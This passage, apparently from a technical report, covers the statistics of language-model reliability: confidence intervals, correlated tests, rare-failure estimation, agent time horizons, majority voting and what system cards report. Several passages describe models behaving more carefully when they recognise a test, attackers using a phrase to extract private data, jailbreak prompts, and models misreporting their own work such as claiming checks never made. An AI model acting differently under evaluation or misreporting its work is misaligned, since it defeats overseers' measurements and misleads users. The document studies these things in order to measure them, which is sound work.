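Evaluators of language models have been slow to adopt such methods. When *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out the basic statistics, most scores on question-and-answer benchmarks still had no error bars. Miller recommends publishing each score with its standard error and the number of questions. For right-or-wrong answers, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, or 1.96 · √(p · (1 − p) / n), the same as for the rows of a domain table.

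Running every question several times also reduces the error, but only the part that comes from run-to-run variation. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success on each question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two runs per question then reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four runs reduce it by half. Unlimited runs would reduce it by only two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. If a model always fails on the same requests, repeated runs don't reduce the error. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get narrower error bars, because this changes the model being tested and can increase the variation between questions.

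Miller's interval assumes that sampling errors follow a normal distribution. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this assumption for large samples, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that it works badly with fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, allows a failure rate of up to 16%.

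In simulations with 100 questions, Miller's kind of interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time instead of 95%, averaged over models with every level of accuracy. The shortfall is much larger for reliable models. If a model fails on 1% of tasks, it will pass every task in a 100-task test 37% of the time. The interval then has no width and misses the true rate, so intervals labelled 95% contain the true rate only about 63% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, both of which take a few lines of code.

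Small tests are common because good questions are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention a set of 510 contracts that law students and lawyers annotated at an estimated cost of $2 million. At the same price per document, the 3,000 cases needed for a bound of 0.1% would cost about $12 million.

### Fixed questions and the wider population

An error bar also depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. The first is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, and the second is how well it would do on the whole population of similar questions.

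The difference is largest for a model that always gives the same answers. If it gets 190 of 200 questions right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 95%, with no sampling error. Its generalized accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%, because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder. NIST compared 22 models on three benchmarks and notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

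Users need the generalized figure because few of them will ask the benchmark's own questions. That figure still covers only questions of the same kind as the benchmark's.

NIST also demonstrates a statistical model that estimates how difficult each question is and how capable each language model is. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it requires more assumptions. It can separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested language models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy questions, the table questions produced more consistent results when repeated, but results differed more from one question to another. Repeating the runs would therefore help less on the table questions, and adding new questions would help more.

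### Correlated tests

All of these formulas treat the tests as independent. Benchmark questions often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is the number of tests in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Dividing the total number of tests by the design effect gives the number of independent tests that would be equally informative.

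Suppose a company tests 2,000 responses in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 between responses in the same group. The design effect is 1 + 9 · 0.3 = 3.7, so the 2,000 responses are equivalent to about 540 independent ones. If none failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be roughly 0.55%, compared with 0.15% if all the responses were independent. With a correlation of 1, they would be equivalent to only 200 independent responses, one for each group.

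Correlations in real benchmarks can be larger or much smaller than this. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small open model on GSM-Symbolic, which makes templates from school mathematics problems and fills in different names and numbers. Problems from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw to another. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the correct score only 51% of the time. By the formula, those 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones.

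On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.035. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 drawn at random. In Miller's analysis of reading tests taken by Anthropic's models, allowing for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on DROP but increased it by only 10% on RACE-H.

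Qiu's measurements support the formula as a planning tool, though the formula underestimated the extra variation on GSM-Symbolic by 13 to 21%. A version that also accounted for the limited supply of templates came within a few percent. Both versions need a value for ρ, which can't be estimated well from a test with few groups. Qiu took it from earlier results, and on SWE-bench the published results of ten other systems were enough to plan the test of a typical new system.

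If no test fails, the results can't provide an estimate of ρ, because they are all the same whether or not the tests are related. Anyone who publishes a rule-of-three bound therefore needs other evidence to justify assuming independence or a particular value of ρ.

### Measuring failure rates below 0.1%

Some researchers have tried to measure rare failures with fewer tests, usually with a target of "five nines", or 99.999% reliability. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within 10% takes about 10 million randomly chosen tests, enough to expect 100 failures. A bound takes fewer tests, since 300,000 without a failure would show at 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000.

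They reduce the number by concentrating on the inputs that are most likely to cause failures. They took nine mathematics templates and filled in the blanks of each in about 100,000 ways. Three fairly small models answered each question several times, and the majority answer counted. Voting removes most random errors and leaves the systematic ones, which turned out to be highly concentrated:

| Model | Value in the problem | Share of the model's failures on that template |
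|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 cup of water | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2/7 of the golf balls are blue | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | An area of 35 | 81% |

The Qwen model, for example, tended to convert the cup of water into teaspoons, which the problem didn't call for.

The method finds such values automatically. It starts by choosing each value for a blank with equal probability. After each of ten rounds, it raises the probability of the values that appeared in questions the model failed. The final sample contains many questions the model is likely to fail, and importance sampling corrects for this when estimating the failure rate.

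The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template with 16 answers per vote, but there was almost no saving on the same template with four answers per vote. Across the 17 combinations of model and template with the largest votes, the median saving at one setting was about 4.6-fold. The method helped most where failures were rare and concentrated. It hardly helped on a template where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time.

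The study's estimates showed differences between models that would score nearly perfectly on ordinary benchmarks. On one template, the failure rate was 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen, which puts all three at three nines rather than five. For a model with no failures in a million samples, the study gives an upper bound of 0.00053% on the failure rate. This is better than five nines but covers only one template. The study also drew its samples from 16 to 40 stored answers per question, because generating a fresh answer for each sample would have cost too much.

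The method needs conditions that most real services don't meet. The tester must be able to list the possible inputs and know how often each occurs, and a program must be able to check the answers. Kim and colleagues also expect smaller savings without majority voting, and they haven't tried the method on larger models. If the search misses a rare group of failing inputs, the estimate can be too low and its interval too narrow. To reduce this risk, Kim and colleagues draw between 10% and 50% of the final sample from the original distribution.

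Extending the results to other questions would be harder. Qiu found that about three quarters of the variation in a model's success on GSM-Symbolic came from differences between templates, so a very low failure rate on one template is weak evidence about the failure rate on another.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A test can be informative even if nothing fails. A request that gets a bad answer once in 1,000 tries is more worrying than one that gets it once in a billion, though both would probably pass a single test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the request's elicitation probability. It equals q(x), the probability that the model fails on request x, when only one kind of failure is counted.

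Researchers can calculate the probability that a model will produce a particular harmful sentence directly from the probabilities it assigns to each successive token. This can reveal a one-in-a-million chance without a million runs, but it doesn't count other phrasings of the same harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of requests grows predictably as the set gets larger. Each time the number of requests increases tenfold, −ln(p) shrinks by about the same factor, where p is the riskiest request's elicitation probability. Suppose p is typically 0.01% for 100 requests and 0.1% for 1,000. Then −ln(p) falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor again gives 5.2 for 10,000 requests and 3.9 for 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.6% and 2%. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

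They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly with Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

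A factor of ten is a wide margin for a datasheet, but the rule of three provides even less information about these cases. After 900 requests without a failure, it bounds the failure rate at 0.33%, which allows about 300 failures in 90,000 requests. With a forecast, the developer could judge whether the real number is likely to be close to 300 or close to zero.

Unlike a confidence bound, the forecast has no stated chance of being wrong. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. The deployments they simulated were at most 1,000 times larger than their largest test sets, so forecasts for billions of requests would extend the trend beyond the range they checked. They also assumed that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests.

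### When the test conditions are wrong

A bound holds only if the assumptions behind it are correct. In a mailing-list exchange, Bishop (2015), in *Statistical Assessment of SW*, wrote down what happens in the worst case, where a system with wrong assumptions always fails:

expected failure rate = P(assumptions wrong) · 1 + P(assumptions right) · bound

Suppose 3,000 tests without a failure give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, but there is a 1% chance that the test conditions didn't match real use. The expected failure rate could then be as high as 1.1%. With 3 million tests, the bound falls to 0.0001%, but the expected rate could still be slightly above 1%. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possible mismatch, which more testing of the same kind doesn't reduce.

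The worst case is usually too pessimistic for a language model, which would rarely fail on every request even if the test was unrepresentative. If there were a 1% chance that the test conditions were wrong, and the failure rate were then 5%, this would add 0.05 percentage points to the expected failure rate. That is still 500 times the bound from 3 million tests. To support a very small figure, a tester therefore has to be almost certain about the judge, the answer key, the operational profile and the independence of the tests. A 1% chance that at least one of them is badly wrong seems low for most current benchmarks.

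Drew Rae, whose message Bishop was answering, argued that nobody can test such assumptions, so reliability predictions rest on blind faith that the errors are small. Ladkin had pointed out earlier in the exchange that any way of assessing a system involves considerable uncertainty, including formal proof, since the proof checker may be unreliable. That is a good reason to keep using statistics, but a bound of one in a million isn't believable when the doubt about the assumptions is far larger.

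Test conditions can misrepresent use for language models in a way that doesn't apply to chips. A model's answer can depend on anything in the text it receives, including signs that the request is part of a test, such as an invented company name or an unusually tidy description of the problem. If the model responds more carefully to such requests, its failure rate will be lower in the test than in use.

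Suppose a model recognises 90% of 3,000 test requests as tests and handles all of those correctly, although it would fail on some similar requests from real users. Only the other 300 requests provide evidence about real use, so the bound should be 1%, not 0.1%. If the model recognises every test, the results provide no bound on failures in real use. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't correct for this. Sending requests from real records through the ordinary service, with nothing to mark them as tests, would reduce the problem.

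### Attackers

Attackers deliberately make future use differ from the test. Suppose one request in 10 million contains a phrase that makes the model reveal private data. A test of 300,000 ordinary requests would almost certainly miss it, and the resulting bound of one in 100,000 would be correct for ordinary users. An attacker who finds the phrase can send it every time, so the failure rate for that attacker is close to 100%. No operational profile covers this, because the attacker chooses requests after seeing how the model responds.

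A tester can still measure how well the model resists a particular attack. If an automated attacker succeeds on 0.1% of independent attempts, it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues make forecasts of this kind, but only for attackers who don't adapt. Zhao recommends a separate security claim for adaptive attackers, based on adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning. A datasheet could list the attacks tried and the number of attempts and successes, but those figures would not bound the success rate of a new attack.

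## Long tasks and systems built from several models

Makers publish component failure rates mainly so that engineers can calculate how often a whole system will fail. Companies now build systems from language models too. One model may search for documents, another draft a reply and a third check it, or a single agent may work through dozens of steps. Engineers would like to calculate how often these systems will fail in the same way, by combining the failure rates from each model's datasheet.

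### Parts in series and in parallel

Parts are in series if the system needs all of them. If they fail independently, their reliabilities multiply:

system reliability = R₁ · R₂ · … · Rₙ

Suppose a service uses one model to summarise a complaint, a second to translate the summary and a third to file it in a category. If the models succeed 98%, 97% and 99% of the time, the service handles 0.98 · 0.97 · 0.99 = 94.1% of complaints correctly.

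Parts are in parallel if the system needs only one of them. The system fails only when all of them fail, so the failure probabilities multiply instead. Two power supplies that each have a 5% chance of failing will both fail 0.25% of the time.

Whether components fail independently matters much more when they are in parallel than when they are in series. The complaint service must fail on between 3% and 6% (2% + 3% + 1%) of complaints, however the failures are related. If they are independent, it fails on 5.9%, which is close to the worst case. For the two power supplies, the range is 0 to 5%, and assuming independence gives a figure close to the best case.

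In both cases, the figures must describe how the parts perform inside the system. The translation model in the example receives its text from the summariser, so a 3% failure rate measured on newspaper articles may not apply. A system can also fail when none of its parts has failed. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Each part arguably did its job, so multiplying their reliabilities would not predict the accident.

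### Seventy steps at 99%

An agent's steps are in series if a mistake in any of them ruins the task. If each step has a 99% chance of success, the chance of completing 70 steps is 0.99^70, or about 50%. This estimate can be too high or too low, though it is often used to argue that agents can't do long tasks.

Multiplying the success rates of the steps is too pessimistic if the agent repairs its mistakes. If an agent has a 1% chance of error per step but repairs 80% of its errors, its chance of a lasting error is only 0.2% per step, and it completes 70 steps about 87% of the time. Kwa, West and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that newer models adapted to mistakes far more often than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that didn't work.

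The calculation overestimates reliability if steps become harder as the task goes on. An early misreading can spoil all the work built on it, and the agent has to keep track of a growing amount of text. If the error rate rises steadily from 1% at the first step to 3% at the last, the agent completes all 70 steps only about 24% of the time. A test of single steps from a clean start would give a 99% success rate for all three agents.

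The formula is better suited to batches of separate jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task.

### A constant failure rate per minute of human time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI capabilities, tests whole tasks instead of steps. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time, not the agent's working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is defined the same way.

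In early 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

Few companies would accept a component that fails half the time, so they need to convert the horizon to a higher success rate. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to do this. Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time, like a chip on the flat part of the bathtub curve or a radioactive atom. The 50% horizon T₅₀ is then the agent's half-life:

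success rate on a task of length t = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The task length an agent can complete with success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the length it can complete with a 50% success rate.

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon if the 50% horizon is 27 hours |
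|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 0.152 | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 2.3 minutes |

If this were right, one number per model would be enough to calculate the model's reliability on a task of any length. The proposal has a plausible mechanism, since a long task may consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed.

METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than the proposal predicts. The 80% horizon for GPT-5 comes from METR's report on that model, as quoted in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

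| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

Ord considered the gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be within the margin of error. But Kwa and colleagues found that models' 50% horizons were generally four to six times as long as their 80% horizons, while a constant failure rate implies a ratio of about three. If the ratio they found held for a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the 80% horizon would be 4.5 to 7 hours.

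Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence. METR explains that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 23-minute figure is therefore an extrapolation that depends on the shape of the curve.

### Other curves

In February 2026 Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate (or hazard rate) in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter k for how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is lower and rises if k is higher. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly around 0.6. His estimate for humans was 0.37, so people's success rates fall more slowly than models'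 on very long tasks.

With a falling failure rate, an agent does better on tasks longer than its 50% horizon than Ord first thought, and worse on shorter ones, so its 99% horizon is shorter. Suppose a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours had the same ratio between its 80% and 50% horizons as GPT-5. A Weibull curve through those two points gives a 99% horizon of about 3 minutes, while the log-logistic curve that METR uses gives about 6 minutes. In Hamilton's fits to the full data, the two curves differed much more, and the Weibull curve's 99% horizon was 20 times shorter. The log-logistic curve fitted slightly better, but Ord concluded that one could not tell from the data which was right, and called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

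Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that a task's difficulty for AI hardly changes as the time it takes a human rises from 2 to 30 minutes. The estimates of 3, 6 and 23 minutes all fall within that range, where a task's length is a weak predictor of whether an agent will succeed.

The 50% horizons used in these conversions are also imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even with a constant failure rate, that interval means the 99% horizon could be anywhere from 5 minutes to almost an hour. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler,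 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the data support claims about progress better than they support a specification for one model.

Horizons also depend on the kind of work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons on METR's scale with those that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their own companies. The METR-scale figures were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam inferred them from the models' general benchmark scores, which may explain part of the gap. But METR says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. An engineer would need a horizon for the kind of work the model will do.

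### Whether agents become safer or riskier as they go

A failure rate that appears to fall over time in data pooled from many tasks may be constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The agent succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks were alike, a constant failure rate would imply success on 4% of ten-hour tasks. The actual figure is 25%, nearly all of it from the easy tasks, so the pooled failure rate appears to fall. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

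Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that horizon curves of the usual shapes cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within tasks. Repeated runs provide some of the missing information. If an agent nearly always gets the same result when it repeats a task, the tasks must differ greatly in difficulty, which can explain why the curve flattens. This fits METR's report that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

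Ruiqi Zhao applied this idea to METR's records of individual runs and found no evidence that failure rates decline over the course of a task. For the five leading models in METR's first data release, the results pointed to a rising rate. The evidence for a rise was weaker in the second release and disappeared when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed with human testers. A rising rate might mean that errors compound, or only that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs. Separating these explanations would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

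The simplest solution for a datasheet is to replace the curve with the success rate for each range of task lengths the maker has tested, give a confidence bound for each, and leave other lengths blank.

### Majority votes and separately written programs

Redundancy is the usual remedy when a single part isn't reliable enough. With language models, the simple parallel rule works only if there is a way to identify a correct answer, such as automatic tests for code. Otherwise a wrong answer may look just like a right one, and the system has to choose an answer by vote.

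Butler and Finelli give the formula for three versions that each fail independently with probability p:

chance that at least two fail = 3p² − 2p³

If three models each err 5% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of them err in 0.7% of cases. A wrong answer wins a majority vote in at most that share of cases, because two models that both err may give different wrong answers.

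If the models' errors aren't independent, a majority vote could do worse than a single model. Three models with 5% error rates make 15 errors per 100 requests between them. A wrong majority requires at least two errors on the same request, so the vote could be wrong on up to 7.5% of requests.

In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The experiment could reveal only shared mistakes in programming, because all the programs followed the same specification. A mistake in the specification would have affected every program, so a vote among them would not have caught it.

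Voting still reduced failures substantially. Daniels and Tudor cite a 1997 analysis of the same data by Hatton, in which a majority vote of three programs failed 5 to 9 times less often than a single program. If the programs failed independently and each failed once in 1,000 runs, the vote would fail about 330 times less often. The more reliable the individual programs are, the more the independence assumption overstates the benefit of voting.

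### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

| Set of multiple-choice results | Models | Same wrong answer, average pair | Same wrong answer if models chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
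| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. A buyer therefore can't rely on brand names to choose independent models.

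These percentages don't show how often two models are both wrong on the same question, which an engineer would also need to know. The random baseline is too low because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, ran 38 models five times each on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they took the cases where at least one was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They then corrected for the models' error rates and for tempting wrong answers, so that a score of 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means the maximum possible. The average pair scored well above 0.

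They also looked for a way to predict which models fail more independently. Their method compresses two models' answers to open-ended prompts into one file, which is smaller when the answers share more patterns. Pairs with the most similar patterns had an average score of 0.167, and pairs with the least similar had 0.086. Comparing the answers by meaning did not help, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139. The compression measure could help a company choose models for a vote, but its correlation with shared failure is modest (about −0.2), and even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than expected by chance.

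Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated a system with parallel parts. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, roughly 60 times the 0.3% predicted by the parallel formula, which assumes independent rankings. Some of the agreement between rankings is presumably justified, since some applicants suit the job better than others.

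A model that reviews another model's answers can share its errors too. If the reviewer catches 90% of the errors, a 5% error rate falls to 0.5%. If it catches only 60%, 2% of the answers are still wrong after review. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that model judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. The catch rate therefore has to be measured on errors made by the particular model under review.

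### The common-cause share

Safety engineers have long had to deal with failures that strike several redundant parts at once, such as a flood that reaches both pumps. They often use a simple correction called the beta factor. It assumes that a share β of each part's failures has a common cause that disables all the redundant parts together, and that the rest are independent. For a majority vote of three, the failure probability is approximately

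β · p + 3 · [(1 − β) · p]²

The first term covers the common causes and the second covers two independent failures on the same request.

| Common-cause share β | Vote fails, if each model fails 5% of the time | Vote fails, if each model fails 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.0003% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.010% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 0.020% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.050% |

With a common-cause share (β) of 10%, a vote among models with 5% error rates is still more than four times as reliable as one model. For models that fail once in 1,000 requests, the vote fails 34 times as often as it would if the models failed independently. However good the models are, voting can't improve reliability by a factor of more than about 1/β. Hatton's gain of 5 to 9 times would correspond to a common-cause share of roughly 11% to 20%.

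No single value of β would suit language models. Tieman and Markou show four example pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2% and 47% of the time, depending on the pair. If the models in each pair erred equally often, shared mistakes made up at most 4% of each model's errors in the pair with the least overlap and at most 63% in the pair with the most. A vote of three models that each err 5% of the time would fail on 0.9% of requests if β were 4%, and on 3.3% if it were 63%. The overlap could be different on easier questions, where the models err less often.

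Three runs of the same model usually share even more causes of failure. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks where its results are mixed, about two thirds of its failures on tasks of around two hours are on tasks it never solves. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and warn against multiplying the agents' reliabilities. A safeguard of a different kind should share fewer causes of failure with the model. For example, a program that recalculates an invoice's total is unlikely to make the same mistake as the model that wrote the invoice.

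### What a datasheet would need to add

A system calculation needs several figures that a model's overall failure rate doesn't include.

| Part of the calculation | Figure needed |
|---|---|
| Steps or models in series | Failure rate on the kind of input the previous part produces, including flawed input |
| Repair | Share of its own and earlier errors that the model corrects, passes on or reports |
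| Long tasks | Success rate at several lengths of the same task, over repeated runs |
| Voting | Share of requests on which named combinations of models give the same wrong answer |
| Review | Share of each named model's errors that the reviewer catches |

The maker could measure the first three alone. It would also have to count reported failures separately from unnoticed ones, because a system can send a reported failure to a person but will pass an unnoticed one to the next step.

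The last two rows describe combinations of models, so a maker can't supply them by testing only its own product. The 38 models in Tieman and Markou's study form 703 pairs and 8,436 groups of three, and a new version of any model would make the figures for every combination that includes it out of date. An independent laboratory could run every model on the same requests and publish each answer, so buyers could calculate the overlap for the models they are considering.

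Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can verify independence at the failure rates aviation requires, because the joint failures are too rare to observe. Current language models make errors often enough that their joint failures can be counted. A company that tests its three-model vote on 1,000 of its own requests should see about 7 wrong majorities if the models fail independently and about 27 if half of their failures have a common cause.

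## What model cards, system cards and evaluation standards report

A company choosing a model has to rely mostly on what makers and outside testers publish about it. A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, while a chip maker can state a part's failure rate, temperature and confidence level in a line or two. System cards grew out of shorter documents that researchers proposed around 2018, one of which was openly modeled on component datasheets.

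### Documents modelled on component datasheets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a datasheet describing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended use. At the time, people were training models on data with no such documentation. The paper lists questions for a dataset's creators: why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what others should use it for, and who will maintain it. The answers are mostly prose, and they don't include a failure rate because a dataset doesn't perform a task.

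Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) came much closer to a reliability datasheet in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card gives the model's intended use and its performance, with separate results for relevant groups of people and conditions. It should also show how uncertain the results are, for example with confidence intervals or the number of runs behind an average. One of their example cards, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, gives error rates by age and gender with 95% confidence intervals. Error rates are easier to report for a smile detector than for a language model, because a smile detector has one task and its answer is either right or wrong.

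In *FactSheets* (2019), Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM proposed documenting whole AI services, since customers use the service, not the separate models inside it. They borrowed from the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a seller declares that a product meets a given standard. AI services had no accuracy standard to meet, so a FactSheet consists of the supplier's answers to questions about purpose, performance, safety, security and the origin of the data and models.

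Model cards became common, but they often lack evaluation results. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the evaluation and limitations sections were among those they most often left empty.

### What the component standards require

IEC 61709 sets out reference conditions for each type of component, so a manufacturer whose failure rates follow the standard doesn't have to describe those conditions again, and the datasheet can be short. The standard itself is long, with 250 pages in the bilingual edition, including annexes on failure modes, building a failure-rate database and presenting the data. Language models have no shared reference conditions, so each system card has to describe its own, which is part of why a card can run to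 200 pages.

IEEE 1413 covers reliability predictions but doesn't prescribe a method for making them. It requires whoever publishes a prediction to identify the data sources, the assumptions (including any made to fill gaps in the data), the sources of uncertainty, the limitations and the confidence level. These disclosures let readers see what a prediction is based on, though the prediction can still be wrong.

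Peter and colleagues give an example of why this is useful. Field records of failed parts often lack essential details, but there are too few records to discard any. Analysts who derive handbook failure rates can therefore put the incomplete records in a "missing" category and treat it as a separate operating condition. Someone who sees only the final failure rate cannot tell that this was done.

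### Failures and test requests in two system cards

Two system cards from September 2026 show how much progress the leading developers have made. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September, two days after Anthropic's. Both models now have successors.

OpenAI defines failure separately for each test, usually quite clearly. Three of the tests cover failures a customer would care about. A response fails the first if OpenAI's safety policies disallow it, the second if it contains any factual error, and the third if the model misrepresents its own work, for example by reporting a check it never made.

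But the rates don't apply to ordinary use, as OpenAI repeatedly warns. It built its main safety tests from difficult conversations that earlier models had handled poorly, and its hallucination test from conversations where users had reported a factual error. This is debug testing in Zhao's sense, so the error rates are much higher than a typical user would see.

Choosing requests in this way also favours new models over old ones. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of all requests, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester collects requests that the first model always fails, the first model's failure rate on them is 100% and the second's is about 5%. The second model looks twenty times better, although the two are equally reliable. OpenAI says it expected its older models to do worse on its test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, because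 the prompts were designed to defeat those models. GPT-6 Astra may well be a large improvement, but these tests probably exaggerate it.

### Test conditions and a factor that did not carry over

Test conditions vary within a single card. OpenAI runs most of its safety tests without the filters and other safeguards used in its products. This is a sensible way to test the model itself, but a buyer would also need to know how much the safeguards reduce the failure rate.

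For one test, OpenAI reports results both with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when the model must ask the user for approval. The model worked in simulated office applications on tasks designed to elicit mistakes, such as unauthorised purchases or leaks of private data. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Harmful outcomes | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
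|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the policy | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Conversion factor | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.88 |

Results from the three GPT-5.6 models suggest a fairly stable conversion factor of about 0.4. Applying that factor to GPT-6 Astra would have predicted a failure rate of 1.2% to 1.5% with the policy. The measured rate was at least twice that, probably because Astra's training had already removed most of the mistakes that the policy had prevented in earlier models. The military handbook's predictions failed in much the same way when engineers applied its old formulas to new memory chips.

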